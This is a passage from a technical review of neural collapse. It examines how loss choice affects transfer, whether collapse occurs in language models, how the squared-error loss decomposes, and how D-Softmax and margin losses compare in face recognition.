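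Kornblith and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks per loss, then froze the features and trained linear classifiers on eight other datasets. The table shows five of the losses and two of the datasets, photographs of food and of cars:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | R² | Food (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
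| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, and cosine softmax computes scores from angles alone. Across the losses, the rank correlation between R² and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Kornblith and colleagues call R² "class separation", but it also rises when classes become tighter, so the result doesn't show whether greater separation or tighter classes harm transfer.

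They also changed R² while keeping the same loss, by varying the temperature, which is the constant that divides the cosines in cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 made the features more specialised for the ImageNet classes. R² rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%.

A high R² did help when the classes stayed the same. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final classifier and learned a new one for ImageNet from 40,000 images, features with higher R² gave better accuracy. When they fine-tuned the whole network on a new task, the choice of loss mattered little, with average accuracy of 86.2% after cross-entropy and 85.6% after squared error. They attribute this to the loss mainly affecting late layers, which fine-tuning changes a lot anyway. The harm that Hui and colleagues saw after fine-tuning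 therefore looks less general, because merging classes that the next task has to tell apart is an especially hard case.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) try to control collapse directly. They add a term to the loss that pushes each unit-length feature away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which reduces collapse in most of the network. They follow this part with a small block that has a fixed simplex geometry, to strengthen collapse near the output. They report that the less collapsed features transfer better and the more collapsed ones are better for detecting unfamiliar images. Since the nearest neighbour can belong to any class, the added term affects both separation and spread.

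Reducing spread can also help on the original classes. The method of Zhu and colleagues penalises large distances between features of the same class and enforces a wider margin for classes with more spread. On ImageNet, starting from a pretrained network, the two changes together raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.9% overall and from 56.4% to 59.6% on the hard classes.

### Language models

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and each token in its vocabulary is a class. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers usually expect collapse: few enough classes for a simplex, classes of equal size, unambiguous labels, and training beyond zero error. Language models meet none of them. The models in the paper had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 feature dimensions, too few for a simplex.

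Ambiguity is a more basic obstacle. Over half of the stories in their training data begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. The model computes the same feature for this opening whatever comes next, so several classes share that feature, and their features can't all shrink to separate points.

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Larger and longer-trained models had less relative spread and more evenly distributed class means. Both properties correlated with better predictions on new text, even among models that differed only in their random seed. However, the class vectors did not become aligned with the class means.

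Their measure of spread also depends on scale. It divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every feature cuts the measure to a quarter. Abrahao found that a measure of this kind had created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the same work. Measures that don't depend on scale showed no consistent trend across 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of variance within tokens was 79–91% in 13 of the models and 69% in the other.

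Abrahao argues that this spread is not unfinished collapse but information about the context, which the model needs for its predictions. The supporting proof concerns two tokens, a and b:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R².

D is the mean squared distance of the features from their common mean, q is the average probability of a, I is the information that the context gives about which token follows, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two class vectors. If context matters, the features must vary. But D covers both tokens together, so the bound allows each token's features to shrink to their own single point. The proof therefore doesn't show that features must vary within a single token, although the argument from ambiguity gives a good reason to expect some variation.

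### Different routes to the same arrangement

Even on MNIST, where collapse is almost complete, the final features do not show whether the class means or the within-class spread changed first. A network might arrange its class means in a simplex and then reduce the spread, reduce the spread first, or do both at once. In each case, Σ_W would end near zero and the cosines between class means would be the same. The usual relative measures do little to identify the order, even when recorded throughout training, because they change when either the separation between classes or the spread within them changes.

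A single cause can also produce both properties. If a network trained with squared error fits its targets of 1 and 0 exactly, all images of a class have identical scores, so the scores have no within-class spread. Measured from their average, the C score vectors have squared length 1 − 1/C and inner products of −1/C, so every pair has cosine −1/(C−1). Fitting the labels is therefore enough to collapse the scores to a simplex. It does not fully explain collapse in the features, because they can still vary in directions that the classifier ignores.

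Networks that predict quantities show a similar effect, though they have no classes to separate. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found that features in the last layers of these networks lie mostly in a space with as many dimensions as the target. Low within-class spread may then be one case of a more general tendency for training to remove variation that isn't needed to predict the targets.

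## Splitting the squared-error loss exactly

For a given classifier, squared error, unlike cross-entropy, splits into one term for the class means and another for the scatter around them. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, used this to split the loss into three terms, which they measured throughout training. The term for the class means fell fastest, and they concluded that networks first space the class means evenly and then compress the classes. The algebra is correct, but the terms can decline in the same order even when the class means never move.

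### Deriving the three terms

Let e_c be the target for class c, a vector with 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. Attach a constant 1 to every feature, so that the bias becomes one more column of the classifier matrix W. The loss is then

L = ½ Ave ‖Wh − e_c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²,

where Ave is the average over training examples and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Suppose the features are fixed. The loss is then a quadratic function of W, and its minimum is the least-squares classifier

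W_LS = (1/C) [μ_1, …, μ_C]ᵀ (Σ_T + μ_G μ_Gᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

This is Webb and Lowe's result, mentioned earlier, with weight decay added. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Ave (W_LS h − e_c)hᵀ + λW_LS = 0.

Now write the actual classifier as W = W_LS + D and multiply out the loss. The terms that are linear in D add up to zero because of the condition just given. What remains is the loss of the least-squares classifier plus a term that depends on D:

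L_gap = ½ tr{D(Σ_T + μ_G μ_Gᵀ + λI)Dᵀ}.

With weight decay, this is positive unless D = 0. It measures how much worse the actual classifier is than the best one for the current features.

The loss of the least-squares classifier splits again. For one example of class c, the error is

W_LS h − e_c = W_LS(h − μ_c) + (W_LS μ_c − e_c).

On squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, as it did in the derivation of Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W. The result is L = L_spread + L_means + L_gap, with

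L_spread = ½ tr{W_LS(Σ_W + λI)W_LSᵀ},

L_means = (1/2C) Σ_c ‖W_LS μ_c − e_c‖².

L_spread is the scatter of the scores within each class, plus the weight-decay penalty. L_means is the classifier's error on the class means.

The last step works for any classifier, not only W_LS. If W were fixed, one term would depend only on the scatter and the other only on the class means, as the two-job account requires. But W_LS contains Σ_T, so it changes whenever the means or the scatter change, and both L_spread and L_means depend on both quantities.

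Han and colleagues call the set of all pairs (W_LS, features) the central path. A network on the central path has L_gap = 0, so its classifier is the best one for its current features, and the loss depends only on the features.

### Measurements on fifteen networks

To see how the terms change, Han and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks with squared error on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared error needs extra rescaling to work well with many classes. All four properties of neural collapse appeared, and spread generally fell faster than in the earlier networks trained with cross-entropy. After training error reached zero, test accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 networks, with a median gain of 0.96 percentage points by the end of training.

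From an early epoch (a pass through the training data) onward, L_gap was negligible compared with the rest of the loss, so these networks were close to the central path for most of training. Of the other two terms, L_means fell faster, and L_spread soon made up nearly all the loss. Han and colleagues interpret this as the network "primarily" arranging its class means in a simplex early on and then compressing the features towards them. The ResNet and DenseNet trained on STL-10 sometimes converged more slowly or went against the general trends, and the researchers suspect the larger images are the cause.

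Because L_gap is small, one can analyze the features without accounting separately for the classifier. The small gap also means that both remaining terms use nearly the same W_LS, so they cannot vary freely.

### Two classes on a line

The smallest possible example has two classes on a line, with means at +1 and −1, within-class variance v and no weight decay. The total variance is 1 + v. The least-squares classifier has weights ±1/(2(1 + v)) and a bias of ½ for each class. At the mean of the positive class, the two scores are

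½ + 1/(2(1 + v)) and ½ − 1/(2(1 + v)),

while the targets are 1 and 0. Each score misses its target by v/(2(1 + v)), so the class-mean term is

L_means = v²/(4(1 + v)²).

The variance of each score within a class is v/(4(1 + v)²). Adding the two scores and halving gives

L_spread = v/(4(1 + v)²).

The terms add up to v/(4(1 + v)), which is the full loss on the central path.

| Within-class variance v | L_spread | L_means | Total |
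|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0207 | 0.2066 | 0.2273 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 |
| 0.1 | 0.0207 | 0.0021 | 0.0227 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 | 0.0025 |

Only the spread changes between rows, and the class means stay at ±1. Yet L_means falls by a factor of 30 between v = 1 and v = 0.1, while L_spread falls by a factor of 3. When the classes overlap heavily, the best classifier gives every example, and the class means, a score close to ½, so L_means is large. As the classes tighten, it becomes steeper and the scores of the class means approach their targets.

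Between v = 10 and v = 1, L_spread triples even though the classes become much tighter, because the steeper classifier magnifies the remaining scatter. Someone who saw only the two loss curves might conclude that the classes had moved apart while each became more spread out.

Moving the means apart can produce the same fall. If v stays at 1 and the means move out to ±m, both formulas hold with 1/m² in place of v. Moving the means from ±1 to ±3.16 therefore takes the two terms from 0.0625 each to 0.0207 and 0.0021. So we can't tell from the two terms whether the classes moved apart or became tighter.

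The scatter and class-mean terms are linked because the classifier adapts. If it is fixed, the scatter term can change on its own. Suppose the weights stay at ±¼, their best values for v = 1. When v falls to 0.1, the scatter term drops from 0.0625 to about 0.0063, while the class-mean term stays at 0.0625.

### Any number of classes

The same thing happens in general. In an appendix, Han and colleagues write both terms using the singular values of the class means after rescaling the features to have the same scatter in every direction. An equivalent and slightly simpler form uses the C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues q_j of Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B, the matrix behind Fisher's discriminant. Each q_j is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in one direction. On the central path without weight decay,

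L_spread = (1/2C) Σ_j q_j/(1 + q_j)²,

L_means = (1/2C) Σ_j 1/(1 + q_j)².

In the two-class example there is one such ratio, q = 1/v. Each direction contributes q_j times as much to L_spread as to L_means. Once the ratios are large, raising all of them tenfold cuts L_spread by a factor of about ten and L_means by a factor of about a hundred, whether the rise comes from separation, compression or both. In any network that stays near the central path and improves steadily, L_means will therefore fall fastest, at least while weight decay has little effect. The measured order is not evidence for two stages, because it follows from the algebra.

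A low L_means does not show that the class means form a simplex either. A simplex aligned with the classifier gives L_means = 0, but so do many other arrangements. For example, three classes in the plane could have means at (2, 0), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and a within-class variance of 0.01 along each axis. Two of the means are only 53° apart as seen from the centre, compared with 120° in a simplex, yet L_means is about 0.0005 and L_spread about 0.0097. Without the within-class scatter, L_means would be exactly zero and the angle would still be 53°. The classifier can stretch an uneven triangle to fit evenly spaced targets, as long as the three means don't lie on one line.

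Weight decay makes the late part of the curves harder to interpret. Han and colleagues include the penalty (λ/2)‖W_LS‖² in L_spread, so L_spread stays above zero even when there is no scatter. In the two-class example, if the penalty leaves out the bias, the formulas hold with v + λ in place of v. With no scatter and λ = 0.0005, a common setting, L_spread is about 0.000125 and L_means is two thousand times smaller. Some of what looks like unfinished compression near the end of training may therefore come from the weight penalty.

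The angles and distances between class means, and tr Σ_W at a known feature scale, would be better evidence of the order in which these changes happen. Han and colleagues plotted the angles and lengths of the class means, and the relative spread. They use these plots to argue against an earlier analysis by Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in which the classes collapse first and the means form a simplex later. In the appendix, they say only that there is no evidence of the simplex forming more slowly than the other properties, which is weaker than saying that it forms first.

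### The theorem on renormalised features

Han and colleagues also prove that training on the central path leads to neural collapse, and they give a formula for its speed. The proof starts from the fact that multiplying all centred features by the same invertible matrix and refitting the least-squares classifier leaves every score unchanged. So multiplying by Σ_W^(−½), which gives the features a within-class variance of 1 in every direction, does not change the loss.

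Their training process takes a small gradient step on the features, rescales them so that Σ_W is again the identity, and repeats. In the limit of very small steps, each ratio q_j follows its own equation,

dq_j/dt = 2q_j / (N C² (1 + q_j)²),

where N is the number of examples per class. All the ratios grow without limit, eventually in proportion to √t, and the ratio between the largest and smallest approaches 1. The rescaled class means therefore approach a simplex while the spread becomes negligible beside their separation.

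The theorem assumes that gradient descent can move the features directly, as free variables, whereas a real network can only change them through shared weights. It also assumes that there is no weight decay, the classifier is exactly W_LS throughout, the global mean starts at zero, and Σ_W stays invertible. The researchers defend most of these assumptions using their measurements or the effect of the bias. They defend the rescaling partly by comparing it to batch normalisation and similar methods, but the comparison is loose because batch normalisation rescales each coordinate over all examples, regardless of class.

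The rescaling matters most for the order of events. It resets the within-class spread after every step, so all progress appears as movement of the class means, even if the original features were becoming tighter. The process therefore can't show a separate stage of compression.

It does give some support for an early simplex in the rescaled features, because in this model the spacing becomes even well before the spread is gone. For large t, the percentage difference between any two of the ratios q_j shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the relative spread 1/q_j shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t. Suppose there are three classes and the two ratios start at 0.33 and 3. By t = 1000N they have reached about 19.0 and 19.6. They are then about 3% apart, but the within-class variance is still about 5% of the between-class variance.

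The result is harder to apply to the original features. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, found an error in the step that turns the growth of these ratios into a statement about tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), the usual measure of relative spread. Han and colleagues had assumed that certain nonzero eigenvalues of two matrices are reciprocals. In a two-dimensional counterexample, one eigenvalue is 5/9 and the other is 5, rather than the 9/5 the assumption requires. The error has no effect when Σ_W is the identity, but it matters for features that are not rescaled.

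### Training without the rescaling

Tirer and colleagues analysed the central path without rescaling the features, and without assuming a zero global mean or an invertible Σ_W. They still treated the features as free variables, but added weight decay on the classifier and allowed a penalty on feature length. They proved that tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B falls at every moment until it reaches zero. If there is no penalty on feature length, tr Σ_W falls while tr Σ_B rises, so the classes tighten and separate at the same time from the start of the path.

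The two-class example shows how such a process could still look like two stages. With free features and no weight decay at all, multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient then has no component that lengthens or shortens the features as a whole, so the total variance stays constant. If p is the share of the variance that lies between classes, the loss is (1 − p)/4 and gradient descent with very small steps gives

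dp/dt = k p(1 − p),

where k is a positive constant. This is an S-shaped curve. While p rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the squared distance between the class means grows tenfold and the within-class variance falls by only 9%. While p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, which takes exactly as long, the squared distance grows by 10% and the within-class variance falls tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, separation appears to come first and compression later. On an ordinary scale, every gain in between-class variance equals the loss in within-class variance at that moment. One equation produces both impressions, so even correct measurements of an early and a late phase wouldn't prove that the network has two mechanisms.

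Tirer and colleagues also modeled nearly collapsed features, requiring later features to stay close to earlier ones. In this model, training reduces the remaining within-class spread more than it reduces irregularities in the arrangement of the class means. They note that this agrees with the usual measurements, in which spread ends up closer to zero than the distance from a simplex does. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks, described earlier, showed the same difference. This fits poorly with the view that networks finish spacing the means before they compress, but the two measures have different units, and their final values don't establish which changed first.

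### Evidence from actual networks

Two papers prove, without treating the features as free variables, that squared-error training can lead to collapse. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, study a three-layer network whose first two layers are extremely wide. They show that if the loss and its gradient are small, the features must be close to collapse within each class, and that gradient flow reaches such solutions. This explains why low spread accompanies low loss, but doesn't show whether the class means settle earlier.

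The second, *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, does separate two time scales. For squared error with weight decay λ and step size η, it proves that the training loss is small after order 1/η steps and that within-class variance is small after order 1/(λη) steps. With λ = 0.01, the second figure is a hundred times the first, apart from logarithmic factors. Both are upper bounds, so either change could happen sooner. The proof assumes layers that narrow with depth, smooth activation functions and a particular initialisation.

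The variance in this result is relative to the longest feature, not to the distance between classes, so it measures compression more directly than the usual ratio does. The paper tested the result on a four-layer network trained on MNIST from unusually large initial weights. Training accuracy peaked early, but within-class variance fell much later, at about the time test accuracy improved. Stronger weight decay made the variance fall earlier. The class means moved closer to equal length and right angles at almost the same time as the variance fell. The delay in this experiment was therefore between fitting the labels and neural collapse as a whole, not between separation and compression.

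Rupa's results with small networks are consistent with this. Low spread, the simplex arrangement and the alignment of class vectors emerged together after training switched to squared error. With cross-entropy alone, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs, although training accuracy had been 100% since epoch 10. In the shorter runs of *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, relative spread fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant.

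The clearest case of two real stages is the two-layer network of Min and colleagues, trained with cross-entropy or a similar loss. While the weights are still very small, each unit either turns towards the average direction of one class or stops responding to any input. After a finite time, every active unit responds to only one class, so the features of different classes are orthogonal. From then on, the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each class and its units. Further training pushes the weights in each group of units towards a single direction, which lines up the features within that class. Separation is therefore complete before compression is, and it makes the later stage possible.

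This order depends on the strong assumption about the inputs described earlier. With more than two classes, the proof also requires each unit to start out favouring one class. These conditions are far from those of an ordinary image classifier, but the proof shows that two stages can occur and what could cause them.

Results for squared error may not carry over to cross-entropy. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) compares the two losses in a model with free features. With squared error and a suitable starting point, the singular values of the score matrix move independently, each along an S-shaped curve towards its target. The softmax in cross-entropy couples them. Garrod and colleagues prove that training from their special starting points still ends in neural collapse, but with eight or more classes the distance from collapse can rise before it falls.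 Small random initial weights usually prevent this rise, which may be why experiments seldom show it.

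## Separating the two objectives in softmax: D-Softmax

He, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Softmax Dissection* that cross-entropy does harm by coupling separation and spread, because once a network has separated its classes widely, the loss largely stops drawing images towards their own class. They replaced softmax cross-entropy with D-Softmax, a loss with two independent terms, and tested it on face recognition.

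In face recognition, each person in the training set is a class, but the finished system has to compare photographs of people who were not in that set. It does this by measuring the angle between the features of two photographs, without using the classifier. Low within-class spread therefore matters more than in ordinary classification. Many of these systems scale features and class vectors to length 1, so that only angles affect the scores.

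### Where the pull fades

Let z_k be the cosine between a feature and the vector of class k. The score is s·z_k, where s is a fixed scale. For an image of class y, cross-entropy becomes

L = log(1 + M/exp(s z_y)), with M = Σ_{k≠y} exp(s z_k).

The pull towards the correct class is the rate at which the loss falls as z_y rises, which is s·M/(M + exp(s z_y)). It is close to s while exp(s z_y) is much smaller than M, and it drops to half of s when the two are equal, at

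z_y = d = log(M)/s.

With s = 32, the pull is at 96% of full strength when z_y is 0.1 below d and at 4% when z_y is 0.1 above d.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes and all the wrong-class cosines are zero. Then M = 999 and d is about 0.22, an angle of 78° between the image and its own class vector. He and colleagues call d the approximate termination point of the optimisation, but long training can bring images much closer to their class vectors. In *SFace*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained a network on images of 10,572 people with s = 20, for which the same calculation gives 62°. The correctly labelled images ended up an average of 44° from their class vectors, where the pull is below 1% of its full strength.

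The entanglement comes from M. If all wrong-class cosines equal c, then d = c + log(C − 1)/s, where C is the number of classes. Lowering c from 0 to −0.1 would lower d from 0.22 to 0.12, so wider separation ends the pull earlier. *RBF-Softmax* similarly criticises softmax losses for optimising only the relative difference between within-class and between-class distances.

But with many classes, c can't fall that far. If the class vectors sum to zero, as they do in a simplex, the wrong-class cosines of any feature average −z_y/(C − 1), which is never below about −0.001 for 1,000 classes. Since the exponential is convex, M stays above about 967 and d above 0.21. The pull fades early mainly because of the scale and the number of classes, and better separation makes it fade only slightly earlier.

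He and colleagues illustrate the effect on a much smaller problem by training three-dimensional features on either five or ten people. The five classes lay further apart than the ten and had more scatter within each class. This fits their argument, but M also has fewer terms with five classes, which lowers d even if the cosines are the same.

### The reverse effect

Entanglement also works the other way. The push away from a wrong class n has strength s·exp(s z_n)/(exp(s z_n) + M_n + exp(s z_y)), where M_n covers the remaining wrong classes. It drops to half strength at

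d′ = log(exp(s z_y) + M_n)/s.

As an image gets closer to its own class vector, d′ rises, and wrong class vectors can be closer to the image before the loss pushes them away strongly. In the example with 1,000 classes, an image at cosine 0.8 with its own class vector has d′ = 0.8, so a wrong class vector at cosine 0.5 receives less than a ten-thousandth of the full push.

*NPCFace* (2020) gives a reason for the link. The gradients of softmax cross-entropy with respect to the scores sum to zero, so the pull towards the correct class always equals the total push away from the others. Any change that sustains one therefore sustains the other.

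Margin losses use this link. *ArcFace*, by Deng, Guo and colleagues, replaces cos θ for the correct class with cos(θ + m), where θ is the angle between the image and its class vector, and m is usually 0.5 radians, or about 29°. An image must then be 29° closer to its class vector to get the same score. SphereFace multiplies the angle instead, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine. With 85,000 classes, s = 32 and wrong-class cosines near zero, the pull fades once θ falls to about 69° for plain softmax and 41° for ArcFace. All three margin losses still combine pull and push in one fraction.

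### The two terms

D-Softmax replaces the changing quantity in each half of the loss with a constant:

L_pull = log(1 + ε/exp(s z_y)),

L_push = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(s z_k)).

In the first term, ε replaces M, so an engineer can choose where the pull fades by setting ε = exp(s d). For d = 0.9 and s = 32, ε is about 3 × 10¹², whereas M is about 85,000 for plain softmax with 85,000 classes. In the second term, 1 replaces exp(s z_y), so the push no longer weakens as the image approaches its own class. The wrong class vector at cosine 0.5 in the example would receive more than 99.9% of the full push.

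The strength of each force no longer depends on the other's, but the two terms do not correspond exactly to within-class spread and class separation. L_push compares individual images with wrong class vectors, so it rises if images scatter towards other classes, even when the class vectors stay fixed. Both terms also move the same features and class vectors.

### Tightness and contrast

A different way to divide cross-entropy leaves the loss itself unchanged. Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, compare it with pairwise losses, which directly reward small distances between images of the same class and large distances between images of different classes. They write cross-entropy for N images as

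[−(1/N) Σ_i w_{y_i}·h_i + (λ/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖²] + [(1/N) Σ_i log Σ_k exp(w_k·h_i) − (λ/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖²].

The λ terms cancel, but with a suitable λ each bracket is convex in the class vectors. Boudiaf and colleagues then minimise each bracket separately. In the first, the best class vectors are proportional to the class means, which leaves a tightness term,

−(1/(2λN²)) Σ h_i·h_j, summed over all pairs from the same class.

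The second bracket leaves a contrastive term that pushes all features apart, including those of the same class. The sum of the two minima can't exceed the original loss, so cross-entropy is an upper bound on a pairwise loss with these two parts.

This is weaker than a split of cross-entropy itself, because each bracket has its own best class vectors and a network has only one set. The tightness term also measures spread only if feature length is fixed. For a class with n_c images, its sum equals n_c²‖μ_c‖², so the term favors class means far from the origin. If every feature has length 1, the mean squared distance from the class mean is 1 − ‖μ_c‖², so a longer mean implies less spread. Without that constraint, the network can lengthen the means by lengthening all its features, without reducing spread. Boudiaf and colleagues state the condition, but fixing the length during training made results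 worse in their experiments.

They also relate both parts to mutual information, which measures how much the features Z reveal about the labels Y:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty or spread. The right-hand side is large when features vary widely overall but little within a class, while the middle expression depends only on how well the features identify the label. The two are equal, so here tightness and contrast together are another way to describe the goal of identifying the label. Mutual information can't exceed H(Y) and reaches that value once the features determine the labels, so it can't explain why classes keep shrinking late in training.

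Boudiaf and colleagues tested ordinary cross-entropy, which couples the two objectives, on image retrieval, using label smoothing and careful tuning. For photographs of birds, the nearest neighbour was the right species 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They attribute the advantage to easier optimisation, because cross-entropy doesn't require a search for informative pairs of images.

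### Face-recognition results

He and colleagues trained 50-layer residual networks on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, with s = 32. On the MegaFace benchmark, the system must find a photograph of the right person among a million distractors. Rank-1 identification is how often its first choice is correct. For IJB-C, the table gives the share of matching pairs the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

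| Loss | MegaFace rank-1 (%) | IJB-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.25 | 85.43 |
| SphereFace | 96.04 | 86.41 |
| ArcFace | 96.97 | 87.29 |
| D-Softmax, d = 0.5 | 92.06 | 85.47 |
| D-Softmax, d = 0.7 | 95.90 | 86.56 |
| D-Softmax, d = 0.9 | 96.94 | 88.17 |
| D-Softmax, d = 1.0 | 96.25 | 86.88 |
| D-Softmax pull (d = 0.9), softmax push | 93.08 | 85.86 |
| D-Softmax pull (d = 0.9), ArcFace push | 97.02 | 88.28 |

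D-Softmax did as well as ArcFace on MegaFace and slightly better on IJB-C. Decoupling alone contributed little. At d = 0.5, the two terms were already independent, but D-Softmax scored only 0.8 points higher than softmax on MegaFace. Raising d to 0.9 added another 4.9 points.

The last two rows of the table show that a stronger pull isn't enough either. In both, *Softmax Dissection* computes the full softmax or ArcFace loss, deletes its gradient for the correct class and adds the D-Softmax pull. With the push from plain softmax, accuracy is only 1.8 points higher than with softmax itself. That push nearly vanishes as images approach their own class, and the stronger pull brings them there sooner. With the push from ArcFace, accuracy matches that of full D-Softmax, even though the strength of this push still depends on how close the image is to its class.

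The network therefore seems to need a pull and a push that both last until the image is close to its class. D-Softmax uses two terms to provide them, while ArcFace uses one term with a margin. He and colleagues explain the last row similarly, noting that ArcFace's push stays strong until the cosine with the correct class exceeds about 0.8.

### Class vectors that start almost orthogonal

The push term takes a lot of computation because it compares every image with every wrong class. To reduce this, He and colleagues tried calculating only a fraction of the term, using either a few images from each batch or a random subset of the wrong classes.

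| Loss | Sampling for the push | MegaFace rank-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| D-Softmax, d = 0.9 | None | 96.94 |
| D-Softmax | 1/16 of images | 96.91 |
| D-Softmax | 1/64 of images | 95.34 |
| D-Softmax | 1/256 of images | 91.53 |
| D-Softmax | 1/64 of wrong classes | 94.72 |
| ArcFace | 1/64 of wrong classes | 93.62 |
| Softmax | 1/64 of wrong classes | 88.27 |

In the fourth row, only one image in each batch of 256 contributed to pushing classes apart, yet the network did slightly better than one trained with full softmax.

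Decoupling has a clear practical benefit when wrong classes are sampled. In plain softmax, keeping 1/64 of the wrong classes divides M by about 64, which lowers d by log(64)/32, or 0.13, so the pull also fades earlier. In D-Softmax, sampling doesn't change the pull. However, the advantage over sampled ArcFace was only about a point, and *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (An, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses margin losses with a random subset of wrong classes and no separate terms.

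He et al. also trained on the faces of 757,000 people. Sampling 1/64 of the wrong classes gave 94.54% on MegaFace, compared with 93.03% for full softmax. It cut the loss layer's time per step from 3.12 to 0.21 seconds, a factor of 15 rather than the 64 claimed in the paper. The whole training step sped up by a factor of less than four.

The network needs little push from the separation term because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. He et al. drew 10,000 random class vectors in 256 dimensions, and nearly all the cosines were between −0.2 and 0.2. After training with softmax, the average cosine was still zero and the variance had risen slightly. They conclude that the separation term mostly keeps the class vectors nearly orthogonal rather than pushing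 them further apart.

There was hardly any room to push the class vectors further apart. For 10,000 vectors in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs can't be lower than about 0.0617, and random vectors already have about 0.0625. If the class vectors are nearly as well separated as possible before training, they might not need to be trained at all, and some researchers do fix them in advance.

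Zhong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In 512 dimensions, the average angle between class vectors was 89.75° after training with normalised softmax, 89.99° with ArcFace and 89.96° with their own loss. The standard deviations were 5.6°, 4.7° and 4.7°, compared with about 2.5° for random vectors. Training had therefore brought some pairs of classes closer together than chance would, perhaps because some people look alike.

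This weakens the idea that the network has to learn separation, at least for class vectors. For features, the push is still needed to stop all images from collapsing to one point. Nearly orthogonal class vectors also don't guarantee well-separated features, because the mean feature of a class can be far from its class vector. Deng and colleagues found an average angle of 44° between the two with normalised softmax, and 14° with ArcFace.

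### Decoupling or a stronger pull

As a control, Deng and colleagues kept normalised softmax and added a term that pulls images towards their class vectors, a term that pushes class vectors apart, or both. The table gives angles on the training images and accuracy on CFP-FP, a test of matching frontal photographs with profiles.

| Loss | Image to own class mean | Class mean to nearest other | CFP-FP (%) |
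|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 50.5° | 59.2° | 89.79 |
| With added pull | 17.5° | 24.1° | 93.81 |
| With added push | 52.7° | 62.4° | 90.67 |
| ArcFace | 38.5° | 65.8° | 95.56 |

The added pull helped much more than the added push, and using both gave 94.00%, hardly better than the pull alone. But the pull also drew the class means together, so the ratio of within-class spread to separation improved much less than the first column suggests. ArcFace had a better ratio and higher accuracy, and adding the same terms to it did not help. Each added term had a fixed weight, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

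Zhong and colleagues tested D-Softmax independently, training on a smaller set of about half a million photographs. On the same IJB-C measure as before, D-Softmax scored 83.56%, well above normalised softmax at 79.88% but below CosFace at 85.03%. ArcFace scored between 81.48% and 84.60%, depending on its margin. D-Softmax therefore improved on softmax outside the original paper, but it showed no general advantage over margin losses in this test.

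Zhong and colleagues' own loss, SFace, also controls the two forces separately. It multiplies the pull by a factor that falls as the image nears its class vector, and the push by a factor that rises as the image nears the vector of a wrong class. SFace scored between 85.95% and 87.27% on IJB-C. However, its best average over five other test sets was 94.93%, against 94.91% for both CosFace and ArcFace. The comparison with D-Softmax favours SFace, because they tuned SFace but ran D-Softmax with only one setting.

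The most telling comparison keeps the two terms separate but holds both factors constant, so neither force switches off at a chosen angle. This version averaged 90.05% accuracy on the five test sets, below the 93.82% of plain softmax. Factors that switch off abruptly gave 94.64%, and smooth ones gave 94.80%. Separate terms can therefore do worse than coupled ones if they keep acting for too long.

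The best stopping point also depends on the data. SFace worked best when the pull weakened at about 50°, much earlier than the 26° that corresponds to d = 0.9. Zhong and colleagues argue that a strict pull moves mislabelled photographs towards the wrong person. When they added more wrong labels, the best angle was larger.

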